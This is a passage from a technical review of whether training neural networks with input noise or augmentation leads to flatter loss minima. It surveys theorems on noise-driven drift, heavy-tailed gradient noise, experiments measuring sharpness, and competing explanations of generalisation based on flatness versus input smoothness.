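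Their theorem for the faster drift can cover Gaussian input noise in a smooth network with squared error. Along the floor, the residuals are zero and Bishop's curvature term vanishes, so the weights move to reduce the slope penalty, towards functions that still fit the training data exactly but have smaller input gradients at the training points. The limiting path is deterministic, so the randomness of individual draws doesn't affect where training goes on this time scale.

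The theorem assumes that the zero-loss weights form a smooth surface and that the loss rises quadratically away from it. ReLU networks satisfy these assumptions only in regions where no unit switches on or off at a training point. Classifiers trained with cross-entropy don't satisfy them, because their loss never reaches zero at finite weights.

After the faster drift has settled, the slower one could still move the network toward particular weights among those that compute the same function. But Shalova and colleagues' theorem about slow drift doesn't apply to input noise. It requires the noise to add only a constant to the averaged loss, and input noise adds the slope penalty. In the two-weight network, this penalty is the same everywhere along ab = 1, but it also pushes ab below 1, which the theorem doesn't cover. The flattening in that network follows from direct calculation rather than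 a general result.

An example from their paper shows how differently the two drifts can act. In the model f(x) = Σ(uⱼ² − vⱼ²)xⱼ, the output is linear in the input but not in the weights, and its slope for coordinate j is uⱼ² − vⱼ². Noise that multiplies each input coordinate by a random factor near 1 gives a penalty proportional to (uⱼ² − vⱼ²)², weighted by the size of that coordinate in the data. Label noise gives a penalty proportional to uⱼ² + vⱼ², with the same weighting. A slope of 1 can come from uⱼ² = 1 and vⱼ² = 0, or from uⱼ² = 10 and vⱼ² = 9. The input-noise penalty is the same for both, but the label-noise penalty is 19 times as large for the second.

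Shalova and colleagues also analysed mini-batch noise, using a variant of SGD that includes or excludes each example independently at each step. This noise alone caused no drift on either time scale. When every example is fitted exactly, every example's gradient is zero, so it makes no difference which ones a batch contains. Input noise still makes the updates random at that point. The third link relies on an analogy with ordinary SGD for the idea that randomness leads to flat minima, and this difference weakens the analogy.

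Away from interpolation, mini-batches do add noise. In *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*, Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026) found that the covariance of this noise closely aligns with the loss Hessian but is not simply proportional to it. Within a single layer, the noise grew roughly in proportion to the curvature under squared error, and faster than that under cross-entropy. The label-noise argument relies on exact proportionality, which makes the weights fluctuate by the same amount in every curved direction.

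### When the drift makes the minimum sharper

Input noise breaks this proportionality because its effect varies between examples. For a network with one output, it acts like label noise with variance σ²‖g(xᵢ)‖² at example i, so it pushes the weights harder at examples where the function is steep than at those where it is flat. The drift then lowers a weighted version of the Hessian trace in which examples where the function is flat hardly count, so the ordinary trace can increase.

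With several outputs there is a further complication, which Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, studied for label noise. They start from an earlier finding that SGD with a small learning rate approximately minimises

L(w) + ¼η × (average squared length of the mini-batch gradient).

They call the average in the second term the gradient fluctuation. With one output, one example per batch and label noise of variance s², the second term equals ¼ηs² tr(H_L), the same extra loss as in the three-stage argument, so lowering the fluctuation also lowers the trace.

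For a network with several outputs, let J_w be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights and Σ the covariance of the label noise. The fluctuation is the average of tr(ΣJ_wJ_wᵀ), and the Hessian trace is the average of tr(J_wJ_wᵀ). The two are proportional if the noise is equally strong in every output and uncorrelated between outputs. Otherwise, SGD can reduce the fluctuation by making the noisier outputs less sensitive to the weights and the less noisy outputs more sensitive, which can raise the trace.

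Xu and colleagues solved the problem exactly for deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several weight matrices in turn. These networks have arbitrarily sharp minima, but all the minima with the lowest fluctuation have the same Hessian trace. That trace is the lowest possible only when the label noise is even across the outputs. In a two-layer network that learns to copy two independent inputs of variance 1, the flattest solution has a trace of 8. If the noise in one output has ten times the standard deviation of the noise in the other, their formula gives a trace of 18.7 for the minima with the lowest fluctuation.

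Whether training appears to flatten or sharpen then depends partly on where it starts. Weights that begin with a trace of 50 would move to a flatter minimum, while those that begin at 8 would move to a sharper one. Xu and colleagues warn that many experiments on SGD and flatness have this problem, because they track sharpness from an arbitrary starting value set by the initialisation.

In experiments with fully connected networks, recurrent networks and transformers, on both regression and classification tasks, training ended at sharper solutions when the label noise was less even, as predicted. In a linear network, sharpening stopped when full-batch gradient descent replaced SGD, which suggests that SGD's randomness caused the sharpening. The theory covers only small learning rates and describes where training ends, not how it gets there.

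For input noise, the equivalent label noise has covariance σ²J₀J₀ᵀ, where J₀ is the input Jacobian. This noise is equally strong in every output direction only if the function is equally steep in all of them, which is unlikely in a trained network. Suppose a two-layer linear network has learned to multiply one input by 10 and another by 1, again with inputs of variance 1. The equivalent noise then has a standard deviation ten times as large in the first output as in the second. For small σ, the formula of Xu and colleagues gives a Hessian trace of 56.9, compared with 44 for the flattest weights that compute the same function.

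So the residual effect would flatten this network if its weights began badly unbalanced, but would sharpen it if they began at the flattest setting. For any two positive slopes in this example, the final trace is less than 1.42 times the minimum, so the effect still rules out extremely sharp weights. The calculation covers only linear networks, and the experiments of Xu and colleagues varied label noise, not input noise.

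### Heavy tails and skew

The drift calculations use only the variance of the gradient noise. Camuto and colleagues (2021) studied the other properties of its distribution. They added noise to the input and every hidden layer, but not to the output, so their method is broader than input noise alone.

Their first theorem compares the noise in the activations with the noise in the gradients. The tails of a random variable can be described by averaging the mth power of its absolute value, taking the mth root, and seeing how the result grows with m. It grows like √m for a Gaussian and like m for a variable with exponential tails. With additive Gaussian noise, it grows no faster than √m for the activations and no faster than m for the gradient noise. Gradients can have heavier tails because the gradient for a weight is a product of two noisy quantities, one from the error and one from the activation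 that the weight multiplies. If the noise multiplies the activations instead, the bound on the gradient noise is looser still, and it loosens further towards the output.

In the two-weight network, c is also skewed. When ab = 1, c equals ξ + ξ², which contains the square of a Gaussian. At ab = 0.917 and σ = 0.3, the skewness of c is about 1.7, compared with 0 for a Gaussian, so large positive values are more common than large negative ones. Camuto and colleagues attribute skewness to nonlinear activation functions, because it disappeared when they repeated a measurement with linear units. But the two-weight network is linear in its input, so nonlinear activations can't be the only source.

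To see how such noise affects training, Camuto and colleagues modelled it with α-stable distributions, which have a tail index α between 0 and 2 and a skewness between −1 and 1. An index of 2 gives a Gaussian, and lower values give tails so heavy that the variance is infinite. These tails are heavier than those in the theorem, which are exponential and so have finite variance. They defend the model as an approximation, showing that α-stable distributions fit samples from heavy-tailed distributions of the relevant kind better than Gaussians do.

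Under this model, training makes occasional large jumps. With Gaussian noise, training has to climb out of a basin gradually, and the time this takes depends mostly on the height of the sides. With heavy-tailed noise, one jump can be enough, so the time depends on the distance to the edge. When the noise is weak and symmetric, the average time to leave a basin is proportional to its width raised to the power α, so training spends more of its time in wide basins.

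Skew can reverse this preference. For a single weight and two basins, one twice as wide as the other, their formula for the ratio of time spent in the wide basin to time spent in the narrow one is

2^α × (1 + θ)/(1 − θ),

where θ is the skewness, positive if it points towards the wide basin. With α = 1.5 and no skew, the ratio is 2.8. With θ = −0.6 it is 0.7, so training spends more time in the narrow basin.

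This result seems to support the third link, but width here means the distance from the minimum to the ridge that separates it from the next basin, while the Hessian measures curvature at the minimum. A wide basin can still curve sharply at its lowest point, so a pull towards wide basins doesn't imply that the Hessian's trace or largest eigenvalue will be small.

The same heavy tails also have a drawback. With Gaussian noise of constant strength, the weights visit the local minima of the averaged loss most often, but heavy-tailed noise can shift the most visited points elsewhere. Camuto and colleagues illustrate this with the one-dimensional loss w⁴/4 − w²/2, whose minima are at −1 and 1. For α = 1.9 the most visited points moved slightly away from the minima, and for α = 1.1 with strong skew they moved a long way. Another theorem in the paper gives an upper bound on the resulting error in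 long-run averages. The bound grows as the tails get heavier and the skew stronger, but an upper bound doesn't prove that the error is large in any particular network.

### Experiments with more draws per step

To measure how much the leftover randomness harms training, Camuto and colleagues averaged the loss over M noise draws before each step, as Wei and colleagues had done to isolate the residual effect of dropout. They first trained four-layer networks to fit a sum of sine waves, using the whole data set at every step to remove mini-batch noise. Networks trained with M = 16 reached a lower training loss than those trained with M = 1.

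They then added artificial noise to the gradients of the M = 16 networks. When they drew the noise from α-stable distributions fitted to the gradient noise at M = 1, training followed the same path as with M = 1. When they drew it from fitted Gaussians, the networks did better than with M = 1. This suggests that the heavy tails and skew cause the harm, and it is the best evidence that the α-stable model is useful despite its infinite variance. In further runs on the sine waves and MNIST digits, the training loss improved steadily as M increased.

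A lower training loss doesn't guarantee better results on new data, so they also measured test loss. They trained networks with two hidden layers on the SVHN house numbers, using multiplicative noise and mini-batches of 512. As they increased the noise variance, the gradient noise became heavier-tailed and more skewed, and networks with larger M began to do better on test data. So the residual effect seems to matter more at high noise levels.

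A final comparison replaced the noise with an explicit penalty that approximates its averaged effect. On both SVHN and CIFAR-10, convolutional networks trained with the penalty had consistently lower test loss than those trained with noise of variance 0.1. This result is harder to interpret than those from the runs that vary M, because the difference may partly reflect the portion of the averaged effect that the penalty omits. In the group's 2020 experiments on SVHN, however, noise and penalty gave nearly the same test loss. How much the residual effect raises test loss may depend on the architecture.

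These results don't contradict the drift towards flat weights in the two-weight network. That drift takes hundreds of steps and leaves the function almost unchanged, while the harm that Camuto and colleagues found appears in the loss itself. The same randomness could cause both, but their experiments can't settle whether it does, because they recorded losses and the shape of the gradient noise but not the Hessian, and because they added noise to every layer except the last. Isolating the residual effect of input noise on flatness would require adding noise to the inputs alone, varying M, and measuring the Hessian trace of the clean loss at the end of training.

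## Flatness measured in networks trained on perturbed inputs

Theory does not settle whether input noise leads a deep network to a flatter minimum, so experiments are needed. A direct test would train the same network with and without Gaussian noise on its inputs and compare the sharpness of the resulting minima. The available experiments are less direct because they add noise to every layer or use image augmentation instead of Gaussian noise. Their results conflict on whether the minima become flatter.

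### The Hessian trace with noise in every layer

Camuto and colleagues (2020) tracked the Hessian trace of small networks during training. The networks had two hidden layers of 32 units each and were trained on SVHN, CIFAR-10 or the Boston house prices. Some were trained with weak Gaussian noise on the input and both hidden layers, some with the equivalent penalty, and others with neither.

The traces with noise and with the penalty were almost identical on all three data sets. Both were lower than in the networks trained with neither on SVHN and the house prices, but not on CIFAR-10. Camuto and colleagues, who published these results only as curves, concluded that noise favours wider minima, and two of their three data sets support this. Since the penalty involves no random draws, the lower trace must come mainly from the noise's average effect.

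The result may not carry over to input noise. Hidden-layer noise directly penalises Jacobians that appear in the Gauss-Newton matrix. The input Jacobian does not appear there, so input noise should lower the trace less reliably. Camuto and colleagues did not report the Hessian for the networks they trained with noise only on the inputs.

### Augmentation and the largest eigenvalue

MacDonald and colleagues measured the largest Hessian eigenvalue instead. Augmentation, mixup and label smoothing lowered the input Jacobian at low strength, but only SAM lowered the eigenvalue. Their main results are for ResNet18, an 18-layer residual network, trained on CIFAR-10 for 90 passes with weight decay of 0.0005. They ran five trials per setting and varied the strength of one method at a time. For augmentation, the strength was the probability of altering an image by padding its edges with four pixels,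 cropping it back to size at a random position and sometimes flipping it.

At the end of training, MacDonald and colleagues measured the Hessian and the input Jacobian on 1,000 clean training images. As augmentation and mixup became stronger, the Jacobian rose again. They expected some rise because they measured only on clean images, and stronger settings leave fewer of those in the training data.

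They repeated the comparison on CIFAR-100 and with VGG11, a convolutional network without skip connections. They trained both architectures with and without batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations to a standard size. The Hessian could also stay large in these networks when the Jacobian was small.

This is the most direct evidence against the second link, though it covers only one measure of sharpness. Crops and flips also differ from Gaussian noise. Four pixels of padding allow 81 crop positions, so cropping and flipping produce at most 162 versions of each image, whereas Gaussian noise produces a continuous range of versions around the original.

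### How much the loss rises around the weights

Yoo and Yoon found flatter minima with some augmentations. They trained WideResNet-40-2, a residual network with wide layers, for 200 passes on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and averaged the results of three networks per setting. They compared ordinary training with five augmentations:

- AugMix blends an image with several altered versions of itself.
- RandAugment applies randomly chosen transformations, such as rotations and colour changes.
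- PixMix mixes the image with other, highly structured pictures.
- DeepAugment passes the image through a distorted image-processing network.
- StyleAug changes its texture and colours to imitate another visual style.

None of the input perturbations is Gaussian noise. Yoo and Yoon used three measures of sharpness, all based on the loss at some distance from the trained weights. Lower values mean a flatter minimum on all three. The PAC-Bayes measure is the reciprocal of the standard deviation of the largest Gaussian weight noise that changes the loss by at most 0.05. The LPF measure is the average loss under Gaussian weight noise of standard deviation 0.05. The third measure, ε-sharpness, depends on how large a weight change it takes to raise the loss by more than 0.1. Yoo and Yoon describe it as the size of that change, but because they treat lower values as flatter, the score is presumably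 a reciprocal as well.

| Training | CIFAR-10: PAC-Bayes | CIFAR-10: LPF | CIFAR-10: ε-sharpness | CIFAR-100: PAC-Bayes | CIFAR-100: LPF | CIFAR-100: ε-sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 166.72 | 1.01 | 10.28 | 179.92 | 2.37 | 8.98 |
| AugMix | 116.70 | 0.52 | 7.42 | 155.74 | 1.87 | 8.35 |
| RandAugment | 113.68 | 0.46 | 7.32 | 151.15 | 1.67 | 7.95 |
| PixMix | 105.30 | 0.37 | 9.19 | 136.07 | 1.40 | 8.00 |
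| DeepAugment | 66.89 | 0.71 | 11.13 | 71.56 | 2.38 | 13.49 |
| StyleAug | 122.76 | 1.14 | 19.84 | 135.48 | 3.39 | 42.82 |

Training with AugMix, RandAugment or PixMix gave flatter minima than ordinary training on every measure. DeepAugment gave the flattest minima by the PAC-Bayes measure, but sharper ones than ordinary training by ε-sharpness. StyleAug's minima were also flatter than those of ordinary training by the PAC-Bayes measure, but their ε-sharpness on CIFAR-100 was nearly five times as high.

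Yoo and Yoon attribute the difference to how close the altered images stay to the originals, because their theory requires the augmentation to cover a neighbourhood of each image. On CIFAR-100, 9.9% of AugMix images fell within a distance of 0.5 of the original, compared with 3.8% for RandAugment, 0.12% for PixMix, 0.01% for DeepAugment and none for StyleAug. These percentages separate the three successful methods from the other two but don't predict the order among the three. Of these three, PixMix had the fewest close images and the lowest PAC-Bayes and LPF scores, while AugMix had the most and the highest, respectively. The five augmentations differ in many other ways, so closeness may not be the cause.

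Gaussian noise is an awkward case for this explanation. Its density is positive everywhere around the original image, so it meets the theory's formal condition, as AugMix is supposed to. But a CIFAR image has 3,072 pixel values, so noise with σ = 0.1 moves almost every copy about 5.5 from the original, and practically none would land within 0.5 on the same pixel scale. Its measured distances would therefore look like StyleAug's.

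The pattern was weaker on larger data sets. Yoo and Yoon trained ResNet18 on tinyImageNet and ImageNet and reported substantially flatter minima for every augmentation except StyleAug. AugMix, RandAugment and PixMix did improve all three flatness scores on tinyImageNet, but only PixMix did so on ImageNet. There, AugMix left the PAC-Bayes score unchanged at 481.93 and lowered the LPF score only from 0.36 to 0.35, while RandAugment and DeepAugment raised the LPF score to 0.40 and 0.44.

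### Augmentation with sharper minima

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) often found the opposite in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*. They trained residual networks, VGG networks and vision transformers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and tinyImageNet, with and without random rotations and crops. For each of ten random seeds, both versions of a network started from the same weights and saw the data in the same order, so the comparison is better controlled than most.

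Two of the measures, the Fisher–Rao norm and relative flatness, are designed to be unaffected by rescaling between layers. A third averages the change in loss over 100 random points close to the trained weights. Augmentation, weight decay and SAM often led to sharper minima than ordinary training, though not in every setting, and many of the differences were statistically significant.

Mason-Williams and colleagues suggest that sharpness reflects the complexity of the function a network has to learn. In a small experiment, they trained networks to separate points on two circles, one inside the other, and moved the inner circle closer to the outer one. Every network classified all the test points correctly, but sharpness, measured by both the Fisher–Rao norm and relative flatness, rose as the gap narrowed.

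A narrower gap also forces the function to change over a shorter distance, so this experiment is compatible with a link between steep functions and sharp minima. Augmentation may have a different effect, since the network has to fit more varied images but may become less sensitive to small changes in each one. Measuring the input Jacobian would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper's sharpness and reliability measures don't include it.

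### Why the results differ

The trace of the Hessian can fall while its largest eigenvalue stays the same. If a Hessian has one eigenvalue of 50 and 10,000 eigenvalues of 0.01, halving the small ones lowers the trace from 150 to 100 and leaves the largest eigenvalue at 50. A lower trace in one experiment is therefore consistent with an unchanged largest eigenvalue in another.

Researchers disagree about whether the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian or its trace matters more for performance on new data. *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) argues for the largest eigenvalue. *How to escape sharp minima with random perturbations* (2023) chooses the trace, partly because earlier work found only a limited correlation between the largest eigenvalue and generalisation. The trace is the more relevant measure for the residual effect, because the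 drift under label noise lowers it.

Both measures also describe the curvature only at the trained weights. Yoo and Yoon avoided them because their theorems concern a whole neighbourhood. On CIFAR-10, their PAC-Bayes scores imply that weight noise with a standard deviation of 0.006 changes the loss by 0.05 after ordinary training, while the same change requires a standard deviation of 0.015 after DeepAugment. If the loss surface were a quadratic bowl, noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 would raise the loss by about 3.5 and 0.56 respectively. The LPF scores, which are average losses at that noise level, are only 1.01 and 0.71. The sixfold difference close to the weights mostly disappears further out, so a Hessian measured at the trained weights could misrepresent the wider region.

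**Clean or perturbed loss.** Weights trained on perturbed images minimise the loss on those images, but the clean loss may still have a slope at those weights. Random weight noise moves up and down this slope equally often, so the slope's effect mostly cancels in an average, but not in a measure based on the worst direction. This could explain why DeepAugment scored well on the PAC-Bayes measure and badly on ε-sharpness, if Yoo and Yoon measured both on clean images. A few directions of high curvature could produce the same pattern. Reporting the size of the clean-loss gradient would help distinguish the two explanations.

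Another problem with the LPF measure is that it averages the loss itself, not the increase in loss, so a network that fits the measured images poorly gets a worse score even if the loss surface around its weights is perfectly flat.

**Confidence.** With cross-entropy, a classifier can look flat simply because it is very sure of its answers. Taleghani, Mohammadi and Marchetti (2026), in *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models*, derived the exact Hessian trace for the final layer of a common type of image classifier. For one image it is

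‖φ‖² Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ),

where φ is the vector of features entering the layer, averaged over the image, and pⱼ is the predicted probability of class j. With ten classes, the sum is about 0.02 if the correct class has probability 0.99 and the others share the rest equally. At 0.9 it is about 0.19. A network that becomes less certain about its training images can therefore have nearly ten times the final-layer trace with features of the same size.

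Camuto and colleagues found that training with noise made networks' predictions less confident on both SVHN and CIFAR-10. Lower confidence would raise the trace and could have contributed to their exception on CIFAR-10, although confidence also fell on SVHN, where the trace decreased. Relative flatness includes the same probabilities, so lower confidence may also explain some of the sharper minima that Mason-Williams and colleagues found. Their Fisher–Rao norm has a similar weakness, because they compute it from the gradient of the loss, which shrinks as a classifier becomes certain of the correct labels.

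Weight decay limits this effect, which is why MacDonald and colleagues used it in their comparison. Without it, ordinary training could easily appear to reach a flatter minimum than training with noise just because its classifier had become more confident.

**The scale of the weights.** Weight decay creates a different problem in networks with batch normalisation. Doubling the weights that feed into a normalisation layer leaves the function essentially unchanged but divides their part of the Hessian by four. Augmentation can affect this scale indirectly:

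1. The gradient of such weights is perpendicular to them, so each step of SGD adds about η²‖∇ℓ‖² to their squared length.
2. Weight decay of strength λ removes about 2ηλ‖w‖² per step.
3. The two balance when ‖w‖² = η‖∇ℓ‖²/(2λ).
4. The gradient is also inversely proportional to the length of the weights. If G is its size for weights of length 1, the balance becomes ‖w‖⁴ = ηG²/(2λ).

Doubling G therefore doubles the squared length of the weights and halves their part of the Hessian, for the same function. Augmentation tends to keep gradients large late in training, because the network keeps receiving images it hasn't fitted. It could lower the trace, the largest eigenvalue or any of the scores that Yoo and Yoon used without making the function smoother. None of these experiments rules this out, and a falling learning rate may prevent the weights from reaching the balance. Measures that don't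 depend on the scale of the weights avoid the problem, but relative flatness is computed for only one layer, so it may miss changes in other layers.

SAM, a method designed to find flat minima, lowered the largest eigenvalue in the experiments of MacDonald and colleagues but often raised the sharpness scores used by Mason-Williams and colleagues. Its apparent success can therefore depend on how flatness is defined and on the training setup.

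### The missing experiment

No published experiment, including those from 2025 and 2026, seems to vary Gaussian input noise alone and measure the sharpness of the trained networks. Recent studies of noise and sharpness vary something else. Xu and colleagues varied the noise in the labels and tracked the Hessian's trace and largest eigenvalue. Ghosh and colleagues added noise to the weights. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) compared batch sizes of 100, 500 and 2,000 images.

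The missing experiment would take little compute. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* trained networks on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with plain SGD and a fixed learning rate, and all 172 runs took about 20 hours on a graphics processor, or about seven minutes each. Measuring the trace is also practical. In tests on small convolutional layers, Taleghani and colleagues found that estimates from 500 random vectors were off by less than 2% on average.

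A useful version would have the following parts:

1. Start every network from the same weights for a given seed, keep the order of the data fixed, and change only σ. Include networks with and without batch normalisation, and train with both squared error and cross-entropy.
2. Train one further group with several noise draws averaged at each step, and another with a direct penalty on the input Jacobian.
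3. Measure the trace and largest eigenvalue of the clean loss, its average and worst rise at several radii, and at least one measure that ignores the scale of the weights.
4. Record the input Jacobian, the clean gradient, the length of the weights and the network's confidence on the training images.
5. Compare networks at equal clean training loss as well as after equal numbers of steps, and repeat the comparison at several learning rates, because the tendency of the largest eigenvalue to settle near 2/η could hide an effect of the noise.

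If both noise and the Jacobian penalty made the function smoother but left every measure of sharpness unchanged, the second link, from smoothness to flatness, would not hold for these networks. If single noise draws lowered the trace more than averaged draws did, the residual effect would be the likely cause. If the trace fell but the scale-free measure didn't, the noise might only have made the weights larger.

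## Does flatness or input smoothness explain better results on new data?

Even if input noise led every network to a flatter minimum, flatness might not be the reason for the better results. The noise also makes the function less sensitive to its input, which could lower the error on new data by itself. In this alternative to the fourth link, flatness sometimes accompanies low input sensitivity but does not cause the improvement.

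### The case for flatness

The case for flatness began with Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's description-length argument. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") turn a similar idea into a guarantee. They compare two distributions over the weights, one chosen before training and one after it. Suppose that both are Gaussian with the same standard deviation s, chosen in advance, and that their centres are the starting weights w₀ and the trained weights w. If errors lie between 0 and 1, then with 95% probability

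error on new data ≤ training error + √[(‖w − w₀‖²/2s² + ln(40√n)) / 2n],

where n is the number of training examples, and both errors are averages over weights drawn from the second distribution.

A flat minimum helps because s can be larger there without raising the training error. For example, if training moves the weights a distance of 10 and n is 50,000, the square root is 0.22 for s = 0.1. For s = 0.01 it is 2.2, which makes the guarantee useless because no error exceeds 1. However, the guarantee also depends on how far training moves the weights, and it applies to randomly disturbed networks rather than to the trained network.

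Yoo and Yoon use flatness in another bound, for test data that differ from the training data. They cover the weight space with balls as wide as the flat region, and one term of the bound grows with the logarithm of the number of balls. This logarithm is proportional to the number of weights, so the term is far above 1 for a network with millions of weights and 50,000 training examples. Flatness may still help, but a bound this loose can't explain the size of any improvement.

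A more informal argument rests on the assumption that the test loss is a copy of the training loss, shifted slightly to one side. The shift raises the loss more at a sharp minimum than at a flat one. Chen and colleagues object that nothing justifies this assumption. If the test loss differs from the training loss by random bumps, a flat minimum can have a larger generalisation gap than a sharp one.

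The accuracy gains that SAM often brings are probably the most persuasive evidence for flatness, but SAM also lowered the input Jacobian in the experiments of MacDonald and colleagues, so its success fits both explanations. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, studied two-layer ReLU networks and found three kinds of setting. In the first, flatness provably implies good generalisation. In the second, some of the flattest networks generalise badly, and methods that minimise sharpness find networks that generalise badly too. In the third, some of the flattest networks also generalise badly, but the same methods still find networks that generalise well, so something other than low sharpness must explain their success.

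### Sharp minima that generalise

The best-known objection comes from Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. It applies to a ReLU network with one hidden layer and has four steps:

1. Multiply all the first-layer weights by a positive number α and divide all the second-layer weights by α. A ReLU unit multiplies its output by α when its input grows by α, so the two changes cancel and the network computes the same function.
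2. The loss is therefore the same before and after. Differentiating twice shows that the Hessian entries for pairs of first-layer weights are divided by α², those for pairs of second-layer weights are multiplied by α², and the mixed entries stay the same.
3. At any minimum where the Hessian isn't zero, at least one diagonal entry is positive. A small enough α makes that entry as large as one likes if it belongs to the first layer, and a large enough α does so if it belongs to the second.
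4. The largest eigenvalue is at least as big as any diagonal entry, so it grows without limit too, and so does the trace.

The same rescaling applies to the earlier two-weight network trained on one example. When both weights start at 1, rescaling with α = 10 raises the Hessian trace from 2 to 100.01 but leaves every prediction unchanged, including those on new data.

Other measures have similar problems. Dinh and colleagues proved that the connected region in Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's definition has infinite volume around every minimum of such a network, provided neither layer is zero, so its volume can't distinguish good minima from bad ones. Measuring the greatest rise in loss within a radius fails because rescaling can shrink the first layer until its length equals the radius, so that the neighbourhood includes weights whose first layer is zero, where the network ignores its input.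 Dinh and colleagues could not find the same fault when the rise is measured only within a random subspace of the weights.

The rescaling argument proves that good generalisation doesn't require flatness, but not that flat minima can generalise badly or that training ever reaches the rescaled weights. Granziol (2020), in *Flatness is a False Friend*, adds that rescaling changes the gradient as much as the Hessian, yet gradient descent still finds good solutions, and that nobody rescales a network during training. These points reasonably support comparing the flatness of networks that have the same architecture and similar training, but they give no reason to expect the flatter ones to generalise better.

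Granziol's own objection concerns minima that training reaches. Under cross-entropy loss, the Hessian shrinks as the classifier becomes more confident. Weight decay keeps the weights small and the classifier less confident, so it should lead to sharper minima, even though it usually improves generalisation. Granziol first tested this on a linear classifier for the MNIST digits, trained for 1,000 passes over the data.

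| Weight decay | Validation accuracy | Largest Hessian eigenvalue | Mean Hessian eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.48% | 12.26 | 0.0132 |
| 0.0001 | 94.00% | 14.17 | 0.0153 |
| 0.0005 | 94.08% | 15.84 | 0.0171 |

Accuracy and sharpness rose together. The curvature of the weight-decay term itself is far too small to account for the increase in sharpness. Weight decay also makes a linear classifier's scores less sensitive to the input, so the more accurate classifiers were probably smoother too, as the input-smoothness explanation would predict.

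A network with 100 hidden units showed the same pattern. Weight decay raised both its accuracy on held-out digits, from 94.4% to 96.7%, and the Frobenius norm of the Hessian (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), from 0.12 to 0.16. On CIFAR-100, an adaptive optimiser combined with weight averaging generalised better than SGD, although its minimum was 30 times as sharp. *A Random Matrix Theory Approach to Damping in Deep Learning* (2020) also reports that adaptive optimisers reach much sharper solutions that generalise better. The weight-decay result relies on a property of cross-entropy, so it doesn't rule out a useful connection between flatness and generalisation under squared error.

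### Do better measures of sharpness settle it?

One reply to the rescaling argument is to use a measure of flatness that rescaling can't change, such as adaptive sharpness, which is measured by disturbing each weight in proportion to its size.

In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) tested several versions of adaptive sharpness on networks trained from scratch on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and on fine-tuned versions of CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, and BERT, a language model. Sharpness didn't correlate well with generalisation. It correlated instead with training settings such as the learning rate, and those settings were linked to better generalisation in some experiments and worse in others. In several cases, sharper networks consistently had lower error on test data from a different distribution.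 Making sharpness invariant to rescaling therefore removes Dinh and colleagues' objection, but it doesn't make sharpness a reliable predictor of generalisation.

The dispute remained open in 2025 and 2026, as the conflicting results of Yoo and Yoon and of Mason-Williams and colleagues show. To reconcile the mixed results, Chen and colleagues argue in the revised version of their paper that sharpness measures how strongly a network compresses small neighbourhoods of its inputs. Whether that compression helps would depend on the task, so we should not expect sharpness to correlate consistently with generalisation.

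### How low input sensitivity limits the error

The rival explanation also has theorems behind it. MacDonald and colleagues assume that the correct labels come from a target function f* whose slope never exceeds some value K, and that the network fits every training example exactly. They also assume that every possible input lies within a distance δ of some training input. For a new input x whose nearest training input is xⱼ, the argument has three steps:

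1. Moving from x to xⱼ changes the network's output by at most δ times its steepest slope near xⱼ.
2. At xⱼ, the network and the target agree.
3. Moving back from xⱼ to x changes the target by at most δK.

The average error on new data is therefore at most

δ × (K + maxᵢ(‖J(xᵢ)‖ + Vᵢ)),

where ‖J(xᵢ)‖ is the largest singular value of the input Jacobian at training input i, and Vᵢ is the most that the Jacobian varies within a distance δ of that input. The weights enter this bound only through the function, so sharpness plays no part in it. Flatness can help only if it comes with a smaller Jacobian.

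Bishop's penalty encourages a small Jacobian at the training points, but this doesn't guarantee a small bound, because the bound also depends on Vᵢ. In the earlier example with two training points and σ = 0.5, noise favoured a curve that was almost flat at both points but had a slope of 4 midway between them. With δ = 1, ‖J‖ + V is about 4 for this curve and 1 for the straight line.

Noise can also prevent the exact fit to the training labels that the bound requires. If the network misses these labels by up to r, step 2 fails and the bound increases by r. So too much noise can raise the bound even if it makes the function very smooth.

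The assumption about coverage is the main weakness. For inputs spread evenly over a cube with sides of length 1, MacDonald and colleagues give a formula for a distance δ that is sufficient with a chosen probability. With 50,000 training examples and a probability of 95%, it gives these values:

| Dimension | δ | Diagonal of the cube |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 10 |

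In 100 dimensions, even the nearest training example can be almost as far away as the opposite corner of the space. More data barely helps, because with n examples in d dimensions the distance δ shrinks like (log n / n)^(1/d). Halving δ takes roughly 2ᵈ times as many examples, or about a thousand times as many for d = 10. Bounds based on the network's complexity usually shrink like 1/√n whatever the dimension of the data, but for deep networks their complexity terms are often so large that the bounds give no useful limit.

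MacDonald and colleagues respond that d is the intrinsic dimension of the data, not the number of pixel values. Natural images vary in far fewer ways than arbitrary pixel arrays, so d may be much smaller than 3,072 for CIFAR. They prove that the coverage condition holds for data spread evenly over a smooth, bounded surface, and for the output of some image generators. But they did not calculate the bound for any trained network, so the bound supports the mechanism but does not predict an error rate.

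Ma and Ying had earlier proved a similar bound that starts from the stability of SGD. They allow a small fraction ε of new inputs to lie further than δ from the training data. If M limits the size of both the network's output and the target, the mean squared error is at most about

n^(1/k) δ² + εM²,

up to factors that depend on the learning rate, the batch size and the first-layer weights. The number k describes how strong a form of stability the minimum has. Stability with k = 1 limits the Hessian trace, and larger values of k limit higher moments of the gradients.

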